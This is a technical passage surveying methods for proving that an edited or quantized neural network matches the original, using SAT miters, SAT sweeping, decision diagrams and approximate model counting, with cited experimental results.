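Cheng and colleagues use existing chip design software for most of the translation. Their program describes each neuron as a module in Verilog, a hardware description language, and connects the modules as in the network. It then connects the network's inputs and outputs to a property module, which outputs 1 when the network does something undesirable. The open-source tools Yosys and ABC turn this circuit into clauses, and the SAT solver CryptoMiniSat searches for an assignment that satisfies them. Comparing two networks would require two network modules and a property module that outputs 1 when their labels differ.

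They made the circuit smaller by sharing counts. Neurons in the same layer receive the same inputs, and because there are only two possible weights, they often have the same weights for many of those inputs. If two neurons have the same weights for four inputs, the circuit can count over those four once and use the result for both. Finding the best way to share is a hard problem, so their program makes greedy choices.

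The tests used one network for MNIST, with 784 inputs, and two for German traffic signs, with 2,352 inputs each. Each network had three hidden layers, with 100, 500 or 1,000 neurons per layer. Each query asked whether any image could make the network give high scores to two particular classes at once, such as "stop" and "priority road". The solver ran 16 threads on a machine with 250 GB of memory and had 90 minutes per query. The table shows seven of the 13 queries.

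| Network | Both scores at least | Answer | Time without sharing | Time with sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 3×100 | 18% | Satisfiable | 2 min 16 s | 54 s |
| MNIST, 3×100 | 60% | Satisfiable | Over 90 min | 10 min 50 s |
| MNIST, 3×100 | 90% | Unsatisfiable | 2 min 5 s | 1 min |
| Traffic signs, 3×500 | 18% | Satisfiable | 10 min 28 s | 4 min 9 s |
| Traffic signs, 3×500 | 60% | Unknown | Over 90 min | Over 90 min |
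| Traffic signs, 3×500 | 95% | Unsatisfiable | 31 min 25 s | 41 min 9 s |
| Traffic signs, 3×1000 | 30% | Satisfiable | Out of memory | 9 min 28 s |

Sharing at least halved the time for most queries and made it feasible to check the largest network. However, it slowed one of the two proofs. One query, at 60% on the middle network, never finished. Cheng and colleagues suspect that 60% is close to the point where the answer changes from satisfiable to unsatisfiable, which makes the search extremely hard.

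These queries all concern a single network and are only a rough guide to comparing two. An equivalence proof needs the answer "unsatisfiable", which the solver returned only twice, both times for extreme thresholds. A comparison also doubles the number of neurons. However, an edited network that keeps most of its weights could share counts with the original. This works directly in the first layer, where both networks receive the same inputs. In later layers, the inputs may differ, so the circuit can share a count only after a proof that they are equal.

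### Equivalence queries on real networks

Narodytska and colleagues defined the equivalence query but did not report running it. Their experiments tested whether networks were robust, meaning that a small change to an image could not change its label. The networks had 200 neurons in the first layer and 100 in each of the next three. For MNIST, the solver solved between 180 and 191 of 200 queries within five minutes each, depending on the size of the allowed change. For digits on photographic backgrounds, it solved 191 queries with the smallest change and proved the network robust on 138 images. With the largest change, it solved 104 queries and proved robustness on three images.

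They also tried splitting the formula after the first block of layers. The solver proposes outputs for the first block, then checks whether the rest of the network can turn them into a wrong label. If not, it finds the reason and rules out every other proposal that would fail for the same reason. Splitting was faster on average for all three datasets but solved fewer of the plain MNIST queries.

The formulas had 1.4 million variables and 5 million clauses on average. An equivalence query over all binarized images would be much larger. In a robustness query, a pixel's bit can change only if its gray value is close to the cut-off, so the encoder can replace many first-layer inputs with constants. When the query covers all images, every input stays variable. With sequential counters and thresholds near the middle, the first layer alone would need about 60 million variables for each network.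 Restricting the query to small regions around test images would avoid this growth.

Kovásznai and colleagues ran equivalence queries on BNNs, using several kinds of solver in parallel. They call the results "promising" and report reasonable running times for medium-sized networks, especially when they combined MiniCARD, which handles counts directly, with the general-purpose solver Z3. *An Automata-Theoretic Approach to Synthesizing Binarized Neural Networks* (2023) describes another use, in which a learning algorithm builds a decision diagram for a BNN on a chosen region. A SAT solver checks whether the diagram and the network are equivalent, and the algorithm uses each counterexample to correct the diagram, which is exact once the solver finds no more.

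Comparing a network with itself is a useful test of the encoding, because the answer has to be "unsatisfiable". Eleftheriadis and colleagues ran this check on networks that were not binarized and got that answer every time. But the check can miss an error that affects both copies in the same way, such as a reversed inequality. To catch that, an engineer can run sample inputs through both the circuit and the real network and compare the outputs.

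Some networks require no counting. In a logic gate network, each neuron is a gate, so *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification* (2025) can translate it directly into clauses. *Scalable Interconnect Learning in Boolean Networks* (2025) uses SAT checks to find gates that compute the same function, then deletes the duplicates. When only the connections into the first layer were learned, there were almost no duplicates to delete. A looser method that merges similar gates cut a network from 9,000 gates to about 4,500. The smaller network was as accurate as one trained at that size from the start, but merging similar gates can change what the network computes, and a strict miter would then reject the edit.

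*An SMT-Based Approach for Verifying Binarized Neural Networks* (Amir, Wu and colleagues, 2020) notes that networks in which only some layers are binarized do not translate readily into a SAT formula, because the remaining layers compute with real numbers.

### From one bit to eight

Most quantized networks use more than one bit per value. Kovásznai, Kiss and Mlinkó (2023) extended the BNN encoding to activations with a few levels, such as −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, in *Formal verification for quantized neural networks*. They represent each value by four bits, one for each cut-off between neighboring levels. A bit is 1 if the value has passed its cut-off, so 0.5 becomes 1, 1, 1, 0. With weights of −1, 0 or 1, the weighted sum is still a count of ones, and the neuron compares it with four thresholds. They tested robustness on 20 MNIST images with three sizes of change, and their tool answered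 all but one of the queries within 20 minutes each.

An 8-bit value would need 255 bits in this code, so ordinary binary numbers are more practical. *Neural Model Checking* (2024) describes a standard conversion. It multiplies each weight by 2ᶠ and drops the fraction. It then multiplies the result by the input and shifts the product f places to the right to undo the scaling. With f = 4, a weight of 0.45 becomes 7. An input of 100 then gives 700, which the shift reduces to 43, while the exact product is 45. A chip that rounds to the nearest integer would return 44, so the circuit has to copy the rounding rule of the hardware that will run the network.

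Multiplying by a constant does not require a general multiplier. Shifting a binary number only moves its wires, so computing 7x as 8x − x takes one subtraction. For a rough gate count of a single neuron, suppose it has 100 inputs of 8 bits and signed 8-bit weights, and that each weight needs three shifted copies of its input, which is about average.

The neuron then has to add 300 numbers of 8 bits, or 2,400 bits in all. A full adder takes in three bits and returns two, so each one removes one bit. Adding these numbers and the bias into one 23-bit total, which is wide enough to avoid overflow, takes about 2,400 full adders, or about 12,000 gates at five gates each. Subtraction adds almost no gates, because inverting the bits of x gives 255 − x and the extra constant can go into the bias. Rounding to the nearest integer needs no extra gates, because the constant it adds before the shift can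 go into the bias too.

The last step is saturation, which limits the output to the range from 0 to 255. If the shift drops eight bits, 15 remain: a sign bit, the eight output bits and six higher bits. Five OR gates detect whether any of the six higher bits is 1, eight more set the output to 255 in that case, and eight AND gates set it to 0 if the total is negative. Saturation uses only 21 gates, and sometimes these are unnecessary. *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (2020) computes the range of values each neuron can take and removes the saturation cases that cannot occur.

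A binarized neuron with 100 inputs needs fewer than 500 gates, so the 8-bit neuron is about 25 times as large. The 8-bit neuron's full adders alone produce about 41,000 clauses, and a layer of 100 such neurons produces about 4 million. The count assumes constant weights and a power-of-two scaling factor. Language models also multiply computed values by each other, and each such 8-bit product takes 64 AND gates and about 50 adders.

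### Allowing small differences

Checking ε-equivalence requires measuring how far apart two numerical outputs are, which XOR gates can't do because they only compare bits. In binary, 127 is 01111111 and 128 is 10000000, so the two differ in all eight bits although their values differ by only 1. The engineer therefore builds an ε-miter, which replaces the XOR gates with a subtractor, a circuit that takes the absolute value, and a comparator that outputs 1 when the difference exceeds ε.

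Chip designers already use this construction for approximate circuits, such as adders and multipliers made slightly inaccurate to save space or power. *Simulation-Guided Approximate Logic Synthesis Under the Maximum Error Constraint* (2025) calls it an error miter. Its output is 1 when the error exceeds a bound B. For integers, a difference of less than ε is at most ε − 1, so an engineer can check ε-equivalence by setting B to ε − 1. The engineer can find the largest error between two 8-bit outputs in eight queries by halving the range of possible bounds each time.

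The design of the comparison circuit affects the solver's running time. *Adaptive Verifiability-Driven Strategy for Evolutionary Approximation of Arithmetic Circuits* (2020) uses specially designed subtractors and comparators because long chains of XOR gates slow SAT solvers down. In this kind of circuit search, a program generates many candidates, and a solver has to confirm each one's error bound within a time limit (*Evolutionary Algorithms in Approximate Computing*, 2021). Engineers could search for network edits in the same way and keep only those whose error bounds the solver can confirm in time.

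According to *Optimization of BDD-based Approximation Error Metrics Calculations* (2022), SAT solvers can find the worst-case error of multipliers of up to 32 bits, but are not suitable for other measures, such as average error. A 32-bit multiplier has about 6,000 gates, roughly half as many as the 8-bit neuron above. Multipliers are unusually hard for SAT solvers for their size, but a whole network contains hundreds or thousands of these neurons.

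Both outputs also have to be on the same scale before the circuit subtracts them. If the original uses 8 bits and the edited network uses 4, the circuit has to multiply each output by its own scaling factor. The comparison is harder when the original uses floating-point numbers, as it usually does before quantization. Floating-point addition rounds after each step, so an exact circuit has to include that rounding and add in the same order as the hardware. Engineers can use a high-precision integer version as the reference instead, but the proof then covers only that version, and they have to bound its difference from the floating-point original separately.

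## Solving the circuit with SAT and matched internal points

Chip designers regularly prove miters that a SAT solver could not handle from the final output alone. This works because an optimized circuit usually still resembles the original. Most rewriting is local, so the two versions share many internal signals that always carry the same value. SAT sweeping relies on this similarity. Its main idea, according to Mishchenko and colleagues, is that the final proof becomes easier as the program finds more equal signals inside the miter.

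Kuehlmann and Krohm introduced sweeping in 1997, originally with decision diagrams, according to a talk by Biere (2024). *Clausal Equivalence Sweeping* (Biere, Fazekas and colleagues, 2024) still describes it as the state of the art. How well it works on neural networks depends on how many signals an edit leaves exactly equal.

### How SAT sweeping works

The program first rewrites the miter using only two-input AND gates and inverters. Before adding a gate, it looks in a table for an existing gate with the same two inputs and, if it finds one, uses that instead. This step, called structural hashing, merges identical parts of the two circuits without calling the solver. The program also simplifies gates with a constant input, since an AND gate with a 0 on one input always outputs 0.

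Hashing misses signals that are equal but wired differently, such as (a AND b) OR (a AND c) and a AND (b OR c). To find candidates, the program runs the miter on random inputs and groups the signals that take the same values every time. Signals in different groups can't be equal, so the program only checks pairs within a group. It builds a small miter for each pair and passes it to a SAT solver to determine whether the two signals are equal on every input.

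The checker starts with the matched pairs nearest the inputs. Once it has merged those, the next pairs depend on shared signals, so each query only has to cover the logic added since the last merge. The solver can also reuse what it learned from one query in the next. Swords (2018) notes in *Incremental SAT Library Integration Using Abstract Stobjs* that this reuse can be much faster than starting afresh each time.

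If a query is unsatisfiable, the program merges the pair. If it is satisfiable, the solver returns an input that separates the two signals, and running that input through the whole miter often splits other groups as well. Mishchenko and colleagues also try the inputs that differ from this counterexample in a single bit, which roughly halved the number of satisfiable queries on problems with many failed matches. If a query reaches its time limit, the program leaves the pair unmerged. It occasionally tries to solve the final output, which may become easy before every pair has been settled.

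Most of the merging can happen without the solver. In *FRAIG-BMC*, Yu, Che and Zhang (2025) compared pairs of circuits with memory over as many clock cycles as they could check in an hour. On an encryption circuit, simplifying constants removed 142,632 gates, hashing removed 749,580, and simulation with SAT queries removed 10,331. Their program reached 39 cycles, while two standard tools reached five. It got further than both tools on 14 of the 17 designs and fell behind on the other three.

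### A two-layer example

An example network has three inputs and two layers of neurons. In the first layer, A fires when at least two inputs are 1, and B fires when all three are. In the second layer, C fires when A fires and B doesn't, and D fires when B fires and A doesn't. The network outputs 1 if C or D fires. D can never fire, because A fires whenever B does.

An engineer notices that D stays off in testing and deletes it. The program that converts the edited network into gates reads the inputs in a different order, so the edited neurons A′ and B′ are wired differently from A and B. The table shows the neurons' outputs on four random inputs and on (1,1,1), which the solver finds later.

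| Neurons | (0,0,1) | (1,0,0) | (0,1,1) | (1,1,0) | (1,1,1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, A′ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B, B′ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| C, C′ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On the four random inputs, A, A′, C and C′ have equal values, and B, B′ and D are always 0. The solver proves that A equals A′, and the program merges them. The program then uses the solver to check whether B can ever be 1, and the solver finds that it is 1 on the input (1,1,1). B and D have different values on this input, and so do A and C.

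The solver next proves that B equals B′. C and C′ now have the same inputs, so hashing merges them without a query. Finally, the solver proves that D is always 0, which leaves C as the original network's output. The miter now compares C with itself, so its output is 0 and the networks are equal. The proof took four small queries and no search on the final output.

### Which matches survive an edit

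There seems to be no published experiment that uses SAT sweeping to compare a trained network with an edited version of it. The following table is therefore inferred from how the algorithm works, not from measured results.

| Edit | Signals that should still match | Work left for the solver |
|---|---|---|
| Changing one late layer | Everything before that layer | The changed layer and those after it |
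| Changing one early layer | Unchanged neurons in that layer, and later neurons that the change does not affect | Most of the network |
| Deleting a neuron that never fires | Everything else | Proving that the neuron never fires |
| Reordering the neurons in a layer | The neurons' outputs, but not all the partial sums inside the next layer | About one query per neuron in the next layer |
| Quantizing or retraining every layer | Mainly neurons that are constant in both networks | Nearly all of both networks |
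| Distillation | Only constants and coincidences | Nearly all of both networks |

Among edits that change a network's weights, an edit to one late layer is the most favorable case. For example, an MNIST network with 784 inputs, hidden layers of 200, 100, 100 and 100 neurons, and ten outputs has 197,800 connections. If an engineer changes only the last hidden layer, hashing merges everything before it, and the miter needs second copies of just 11,000 connections. Instead of being twice as large as one network, the miter is only about 6% larger.

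The solver can first ignore the shared layers and treat their 100 outputs as free inputs. If it proves the remaining parts equal for every combination of those 100 values, the whole networks are equal. If it finds a combination for which they differ, that combination may be one that no image produces, so the engineer has to put the shared layers back and run the query again.

Deleting a neuron that never fires should also work well if its signal enters the next layer's sequential counters without an inverter. Once the solver proves that the signal is always 0, the counter's rule for it reduces to r(i, j) = r(i − 1, j). The counter then has the same gates as the edited network's smaller one, and hashing can merge the two. Proving that the neuron never fires may be the difficult part, especially deep in the network.

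Some neurons are silent only within the input region, so some signals match only there. The random inputs used to find these matches must come from that region, because an input outside it could make two signals differ even if they agree everywhere inside. Yu and colleagues discard random inputs that violate the constraints and, when too few pass, use a SAT solver to generate valid ones. If the region is a box, an engineer can draw each input between its bounds, but a region based on activation patterns would probably need the solver.

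Retraining destroys matches quickly. Suppose a binarized neuron has 101 inputs and fires when at least 51 input-weight products are +1, and retraining flips one of its weights. The old and new neurons disagree only when exactly 50 of the other 100 products are +1. This happens on about 8% of random inputs, so the chance that the neurons agree on 100 random inputs in a row is about one in 4,000. Sweeping can merge only signals that always agree, so it can't merge these two neurons even though they agree about 92% of the time.

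Quantization has a similar effect, since close values such as 43 and 44 can differ in several bits. Methods that bound the difference between two networks layer by layer can use this closeness, but sweeping cannot. A small input region helps somewhat, because many neurons may then stay on or off throughout the region in both networks, and the program can replace them with constants.

### Arithmetic is hard for SAT solvers

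Sweeping can also fail on exactly equal circuits if they contain a lot of arithmetic. Chen and colleagues report that modern SAT solvers could not prove the middle output bits of two 16-bit multipliers equal within 12 hours. They trace the difficulty to long chains of XOR gates, which adders and multipliers use to compute sums. Changing any one input of such a chain changes its output, so the output is undetermined until the solver has fixed every input. In the worst case, a proof about the chain requires exponentially many clauses.

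Their program, HybridCEC, uses a second method for these pairs. In effect, it runs the circuit on every possible input, packing inputs into long integers so that one machine instruction handles many at once. This proved the 16-bit multiplier bits equal in four minutes. However, the running time doubles with each added input bit. Circuits with 32 input bits took up to four minutes, and those with 40 took about half a day.

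For each pair of signals, HybridCEC measures how much of the circuit consists of XOR chains relative to its number of inputs. If the result is above a fixed cut-off, it simulates the circuit on every possible input. Otherwise, it calls a SAT solver. In one industrial circuit, the SAT solver ran for an hour on each of ten pairs without resolving them, while exhaustive simulation resolved each in under three minutes. Simulation failed on another 16 pairs, which the SAT solver proved in less than a hundredth of a second each. HybridCEC also detects when a pair has the same structure as one it has already proved, which let it skip 56% of the pairs.

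Chen and colleagues tested it on 50 industrial arithmetic circuits, with an hour for each.

| Method | Circuits solved |
|---|---|
| HybridCEC | 45 |
| HybridCEC with only SAT queries | 27 |
| One SAT query on the whole miter | 26 |
| Standard sweeping tool (ABC) | 25 |
| One decision diagram for the whole miter | 23 |
| HybridCEC with only exhaustive simulation | 18 |

On these circuits, sweeping with a SAT solver did barely better than giving the solver the whole miter at once. The gain came from combining the two methods.

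It was long unclear whether SAT solvers struggle with multiplication because no short proofs exist or because the solvers fail to find them. Standard solvers implicitly build their proofs by resolution, a rule that combines a clause containing a variable with a clause containing its negation to give a new clause with the remaining terms of both. Liew (2026), in *Associativity of Multiplication Is Hard for Resolution*, proved that for n-bit numbers, any resolution proof of (xy)z = x(yz) has at least 2^(c(n/log n)^(1/4)) steps, for some constant c > 0. The result covers the standard multiplier circuits. A better search strategy therefore cannot give these solvers short proofs of this identity for large n.

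For the equation xy = yx on n-bit numbers, Beame and Liew had earlier found resolution proofs whose length grows no faster than n⁶ log n. This bound is polynomial, but n⁶ already exceeds a billion for 32-bit numbers, and solvers did not find these proofs even with substantial guidance. Liew cites a test on multiplier benchmarks from the 2025 SAT Competition in which the modern solver Kissat did no better than the 20-year-old MiniSat.

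The lower bound describes growth, so it does not rule out checking small multipliers. Three 8-bit numbers have 24 bits in total, so exhaustive simulation can test all 16.8 million combinations. A neuron with 100 8-bit inputs has 800 input bits, far too many for exhaustive simulation. Because its weights are constant, it does not need the general multipliers that language models need, but its adders still contain XOR chains.

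### Algebra and rewriting

Engineers can keep some of this arithmetic away from the SAT solver. The major solvers for arithmetic on binary numbers put the factors of each product in a standard order before building gates, so xy and yx become the same circuit. Engineers could do the same with two networks by adding each neuron's products in the same order in both. Hashing would then merge any sums that have the same inputs and weights.

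Another approach describes each gate by a polynomial. For inputs a and b, an AND gate is ab, a NOT gate is 1 − a, and an XOR gate is a + b − 2ab. A half adder, which adds two bits, has the sum bit s = a + b − 2ab and the carry bit c = ab. Its output value is 2c + s, which simplifies to a + b because the ab terms cancel. To check a multiplier, a program starts from the equation that the multiplier's output should satisfy and replaces each signal with its gate's polynomial, working back from the outputs to the inputs. If all the terms cancel, the multiplier is correct.

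This works on some multipliers with 64 bits or more, but the polynomials explode in size if the last stage uses certain fast adders. *Composing SAT and Algebraic Certificates in Lean for End-to-End Circuit Verification* (2026) describes two remedies that use SAT. One substitutes a different adder in the last stage, and the other guesses linear relations between signals and proves them. Each remedy certified all 192 of the 64-bit multipliers in a standard benchmark. *Avoiding Big Integers* (2026) notes that the SAT proofs in the guessing method can become infeasible if the guessed relations contain large coefficients. *ReVEAL* (2025) instead infers which standard design a multiplier follows and compares the multiplier with a verified one of the same design, which gives SAT sweeping more internal matches.

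These methods work well when a network moves to a chip with different multipliers, because the circuit changes but the function stays the same. They help little with quantization, because two neurons with different weights compute different sums, so the polynomials do not cancel. Thresholds and rounding also depend on individual bits, and Liew notes that deriving facts about bits from an equation between whole numbers can require exponentially many terms.

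### Solvers built for binarized networks

In a binarized network, much of the difficulty comes from turning each neuron's count into clauses. *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) avoids this with MiniSatCS, a SAT solver that accepts the count directly. Suppose a neuron has 100 signals and fires when at least 51 are 1. Encoding this in clauses with a sequential counter would take about 5,100 variables. MiniSatCS stores a single constraint and tracks how many signals it has set to 1 and to 0. Once 51 are 1, it sets the neuron to on. If the neuron must be off and 50 signals are already 1, it sets the other 50 to 0.

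This made the solver more than 100 times as fast as an ordinary one on the same networks. Jia and Rinard also changed how they trained the networks. Spreading zero weights more evenly across the layers made checking 100 to 100,000 times as fast as with an earlier method of removing weights. Penalizing high thresholds gave a further speedup of up to thousands of times. The complete system was 338 to 2,441 times as fast as an exact verifier for real-valued networks of the same architecture. An engineer comparing two networks can use these training methods only on the edited one, because the original is fixed.

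Yang and colleagues built a newer solver, CryptoMiniSat-BNN, which also produces a proof that a separate program can check. The solver gives shorter reasons for its conclusions than MiniSatCS does. If the neuron above must be off but 70 of its signals are 1, MiniSatCS lists all 70 as the cause of the contradiction, while CryptoMiniSat-BNN lists only 51. The shorter clause rules out more of the remaining search.

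They tested three solvers on 125 robustness queries for which the correct answer is "unsatisfiable", with a limit of 500 seconds.

| Solver | How it represents a neuron | Queries solved | Solved with a checked proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaDiCaL | Clauses | 77 | 77 |
| RoundingSat | Linear inequalities | 123 | 67 |
| CryptoMiniSat-BNN | Counts | 125 | 124 |

An equivalence proof also requires an "unsatisfiable" result, so these results are more relevant than tests in which the solver only has to find an adversarial example. But each query covered one network and images that differed from a given image in a limited number of bits. Comparing two networks over a large region would be harder. Matching could still help, because a program can merge two neurons with the same inputs, weights and threshold before passing the formula to the solver.

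### Solvers written for one kind of circuit

A solver can be specialized even further, to a single family of formulas. In *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization*, a coding agent wrote a separate SAT solver for each of 189 families. Each solver cost $37 on average and took about an hour and a half to write. The agent saw 80% of each family's formulas, and the rest were used for testing. Solvers were scored on speed, with a penalty for unsolved formulas. On average, the specialized solvers scored 12 times better than the best of four competition-winning solvers for each family, or five times better when the time for checking proofs was included. A general solver assembled from more than a hundred of the specialized solvers won the SAT track of the 2026 SAT Competition.

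Two of the study's practical tests involved equivalence checking. One used circuits from OpenTitan, an open-source security chip project, and the other used example designs from the chip design package ORFS. The study compared the specialized solver with ABC's equivalence checker, which combines SAT with reasoning about the circuit's structure. In the table, a number above 1 means the specialized solver was faster.

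| Circuits | Speedup without proof checking | Speedup with proof checking |
|---|---|---|
| OpenTitan, 292 original pairs | 1.64 | 1.15 |
| OpenTitan, 8 of 16 new pairs | 3.47 | 2.17 |
| ORFS, 72 original pairs | 2.16 | 0.61 |
| ORFS, 32 new pairs | 2.81 | 1.21 |

The specialized solver did not support the other eight new OpenTitan pairs, which were trees of adders and comparators. ABC solved all 16 new pairs. The gains over general SAT solvers were much larger. On the test formulas, the specialized solvers scored 13 times better for OpenTitan and 72 times better for ORFS, before proof checking. The measures are not identical, but the gap suggests that much of the advantage comes from recovering circuit structure that ABC already uses.

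A company that repeatedly edits the same network could try this approach, since its miters would be similar. It would have to develop the solver on examples of each kind of edit, because a solver developed on changes to late layers might not work on a fully quantized network. How the formula represents counts may matter too. In a separate test on problems with many counting conditions, the fastest specialized solver used a direct list of forbidden combinations, which is one of the worst encodings for general solvers. The study's explanation is that a specialized solver benefits more from an encoding that makes the original problem easy to recognize than from a compact one.

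## Counting the inputs on which two networks differ

When two networks differ, a SAT solver returns one input on which they disagree. They might disagree only on that input, or on half the region. For the pruned neuron, the solver might return (1,0,1), and the engineer would not learn that the networks also disagree on (0,1,1). The engineer can add a clause that excludes the first counterexample and run the solver again, but this takes too long if there are millions of counterexamples. Binary decision diagrams can give the full count if they fit in memory.

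### Comparing two diagrams

A program builds one diagram for each network, combines the two with XOR, and counts the inputs that lead to 1 in the result. To combine them, it moves down both diagrams together, setting the same variable to 0 and then to 1 in each. When it reaches an end point in both, it enters 1 if the end points differ and 0 if they are the same. It keeps a record of the pairs of nodes it has combined, so it handles each pair only once.

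In the running example, the original neuron's diagram tests x₁ and then x₂. If the two are equal, their shared value is the output. If they differ, a test of x₃ decides. The edited neuron's diagram leads to 0 if x₁ is 0, and otherwise outputs x₂. Combining the two gives a diagram with four nodes:

| Node | Variable tested | If it is 0 | If it is 1 | Share of inputs leading to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
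| 1 | x₁ | Go to node 2 | Go to node 3 | 1/4 |
| 2 | x₂ | Output 0 | Go to node 4 | 1/4 |
| 3 | x₂ | Go to node 4 | Output 0 | 1/4 |
| 4 | x₃ | Output 0 | Output 1 | 1/2 |

Two paths lead to terminal 1. The path through nodes 1, 2 and 4 represents the input (0,1,1), and the path through nodes 1, 3 and 4 represents (1,0,1). In larger diagrams, paths often skip variables, and each skipped variable doubles the number of inputs that a path covers. The program therefore works from the bottom up, calculating the share of inputs that lead from each node to terminal 1 as the average of its two successors' shares. The top node's share is 1/4, so the neurons disagree on two of the eight inputs.

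The same diagrams can give separate counts of missed and false warnings. The missed warnings are the inputs for which "the original neuron fires" AND "the edited neuron does not fire" are both true, and the false warnings are those for which only the edited neuron fires.

For a classifier, an engineer can build one diagram per class for each network. Combining the original network's diagram for "pedestrian" with the edited network's diagram for "shadow" gives the number of inputs whose label changed from the first to the second.

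### Variable order and multiplication

Counting is fast once the diagram exists, since the program visits each node only once. Building a diagram small enough to store is harder, and its size can depend heavily on the order of the variables. For example, a diagram that checks whether two n-bit numbers are equal needs 3n test nodes if it tests the first bit of both numbers, then the second bit of both, and so on. If it tests all of the first number before the second, it needs a separate branch for each value of the first number, for a total of 3 × 2ⁿ − 3 test nodes. For 16-bit numbers, that is 48 test nodes in the first order and 196,605 in the second.

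Finding the best order is NP-hard in general, so engineers rely on rules of thumb, such as reading an image row by row. A program can combine two diagrams this way only if they use the same order, so the edited network's diagram may have to use an order that suits the original network better.

For multiplication, no variable order avoids exponential growth. Bryant proved in 1986 that under any order, at least one output bit of an n-bit multiplier needs a diagram with at least 2^(n/8) nodes. This minimum is only 256 nodes for 64-bit numbers, but actual diagrams are far larger.

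The bound applies when both factors vary. It doesn't apply to a neuron, which multiplies its inputs by constants, but it does apply to the products of varying values inside a language model. For a single binarized neuron, the order of the signals doesn't matter, because the diagram only has to track how many have been 1 so far.

With larger weights, the diagram has to track a running total instead. *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks* (Shi, Shih and colleagues, 2020) gives an algorithm that compiles a neuron in pseudo-polynomial time, meaning the time depends on how large the weights are, not just on how many bits they have. For a neuron with 100 one-bit inputs and signed 8-bit weights, the running total can take at most 12,801 values, so about 1.3 million nodes are enough.

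If the inputs also have 8 bits, the order in which the diagram reads the bits matters again. A diagram that reads one whole input after another could need up to 2.6 billion nodes. Reading the lowest bit of every input first, then the next lowest bit of every input, and so on, lowers the limit to about 41 million, because the diagram passes on only a carry and the result of the comparison so far. These limits are for one neuron, and a network's diagram has to combine many neurons.

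### BDD4BNN and its successor

*BDD4BNN* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) builds diagrams directly from the layers of a BNN. *Precise Quantitative Analysis of Binarized Neural Networks* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) extends the method to run on many processor cores. Both versions analyze one network at a time, mainly to count adversarial examples, but they produce the diagrams that a comparison would need.

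The tools first turn each neuron into the condition that at least k of n signals are 1. The diagram for this condition is a grid. Each signal moves the path down one row if it is 1 and right one column if it is 0. The path reaches the end point 1 after k ones and the end point 0 after n − k + 1 zeros. The grid has k(n − k + 1) tests, which is four for the original neuron in the running example and 154,056 for a neuron with 784 inputs and a threshold of 392.

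The program then adds a variable for each neuron's output and requires it to match the neuron's condition. It joins these requirements with AND into one diagram that relates a layer's inputs to its outputs. To connect two layers, the program combines their diagrams and removes the variables between them. The comparisons between classes in the last layer are also counting conditions. The program ends with one diagram per class, which contains only the network's input variables.

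Building the diagrams is much faster when each layer receives only the combinations of values that earlier layers can produce. Zhang and colleagues tested this on a network with 100 inputs and hidden layers of 50 and 20 neurons, for images that differ from a test image in at most two pixels. With this restriction, building the diagrams took 0.42 seconds on one core. Without it, the program had not finished after eight hours.

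Over the full input space, the largest network the tool could compile had 36 inputs and 25 hidden neurons, and its diagrams had 153 million nodes. On a 20-core machine, the parallel version of the tool built them in 40 minutes with one thread and 111 seconds with 39. Compiling a network with 64 inputs and ten hidden neurons did not finish in eight hours. The 36-input network recognized only 27% of handwritten digits, so the networks small enough for an exact count over every possible input are too small to be useful.

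Larger networks are feasible when the input region is smaller. The table gives average times for MNIST networks and ten test images, using 39 threads on the same machine. Each region contains every image that differs from the test image in at most four or five pixels.

| Inputs | Hidden layers | Accuracy | Up to 4 pixels | Up to 5 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 75% | 64 s | 12 min |
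| 100 | 100, 50 | 77% | 45 s | 18 min (8 of 10 finished) |
| 784 | 100 | 85% | 33 min (9 of 10 finished) | 95 min (2 of 10 finished) |
| 784 | 50, 50, 50, 50 | 87% | 38 s | 4.5 min |

The difficulty of compiling a network depends more on the width of its layers than on their number. The network with four layers of 50 neurons was much easier to compile than the one with a single layer of 100. Removing neurons from a wide layer may therefore make the edited network easier to compile, but the comparison also needs diagrams for the original network.

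For the 100-pixel networks, it may be simpler to run every image in the region through both versions. About 4.1 million images differ from a given one in at most four of 100 pixels, and checking them at a million images a second takes about four seconds. The diagrams are more useful at 784 pixels, where about 2.45 trillion images differ from a given one in at most five pixels, and checking them at the same speed would take about 28 days.

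### Learned diagrams and approximate counts

An alternative is to learn an exact diagram from a SAT solver's counterexamples, but a diagram with n nodes takes n equivalence checks and at least 6n² evaluations of individual inputs. Zhang and colleagues compared an earlier learning method with their own on a network with 64 inputs and five hidden neurons. For the images within five pixels of one test image, the learned diagram had 12,297 nodes, which implies about 900 million evaluations. Learning it took seven hours, while their method built a diagram directly in 0.09 seconds.

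Approximate model counting estimates how many assignments satisfy a formula, here the miter with its output set to 1. It does not use diagrams. The program adds a random condition, such as "an odd number of these input bits are 1", which about half of the solutions satisfy. It keeps adding conditions until a SAT solver can list all the solutions that remain. If 12 conditions leave 40 solutions, the estimate is 40 × 2¹², or 163,840. The program repeats this with different random conditions to make a bad estimate less likely.

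The estimate c comes with a guarantee about the true count N:

Pr[N/(1 + ε) ≤ c ≤ (1 + ε)N] ≥ 1 − δ

Here ε is the permitted relative error and δ is the permitted probability of exceeding it. They have different meanings in ε-equivalence and δ-top-1 equivalence. The usual settings are ε = 0.8 and δ = 0.2. With these settings, if two networks differ on 9,000 inputs, the estimate falls between 5,000 and 16,200 with a probability of at least 80%.

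Baluta and colleagues' first example of such a count is the number of inputs on which two networks differ. They proved that exact counting for BNNs is #P-hard, which means it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of any Boolean formula. Their tool, NPAQ, produced estimates for 97.1% of 1,056 formulas within 24 hours each, for networks with one to three hidden layers of 50 to 200 neurons. The formula must be built so that each input counts only once. If the translation into clauses left an extra variable free, a single input would count as two solutions.

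Random sampling is much simpler, but its guarantee is weaker. If the networks agree on a million random inputs, an engineer can be 95% confident that they disagree on less than about 0.0003% of the region. In a region of 2⁶⁴ inputs, that could still be 55 trillion disagreements. Baluta and colleagues note that no efficient sampling method can guarantee a small relative error on every such problem unless NP = RP, which most complexity theorists doubt. Approximate counters avoid this limit by calling a SAT solver, which can find solutions that random sampling would almost never find.

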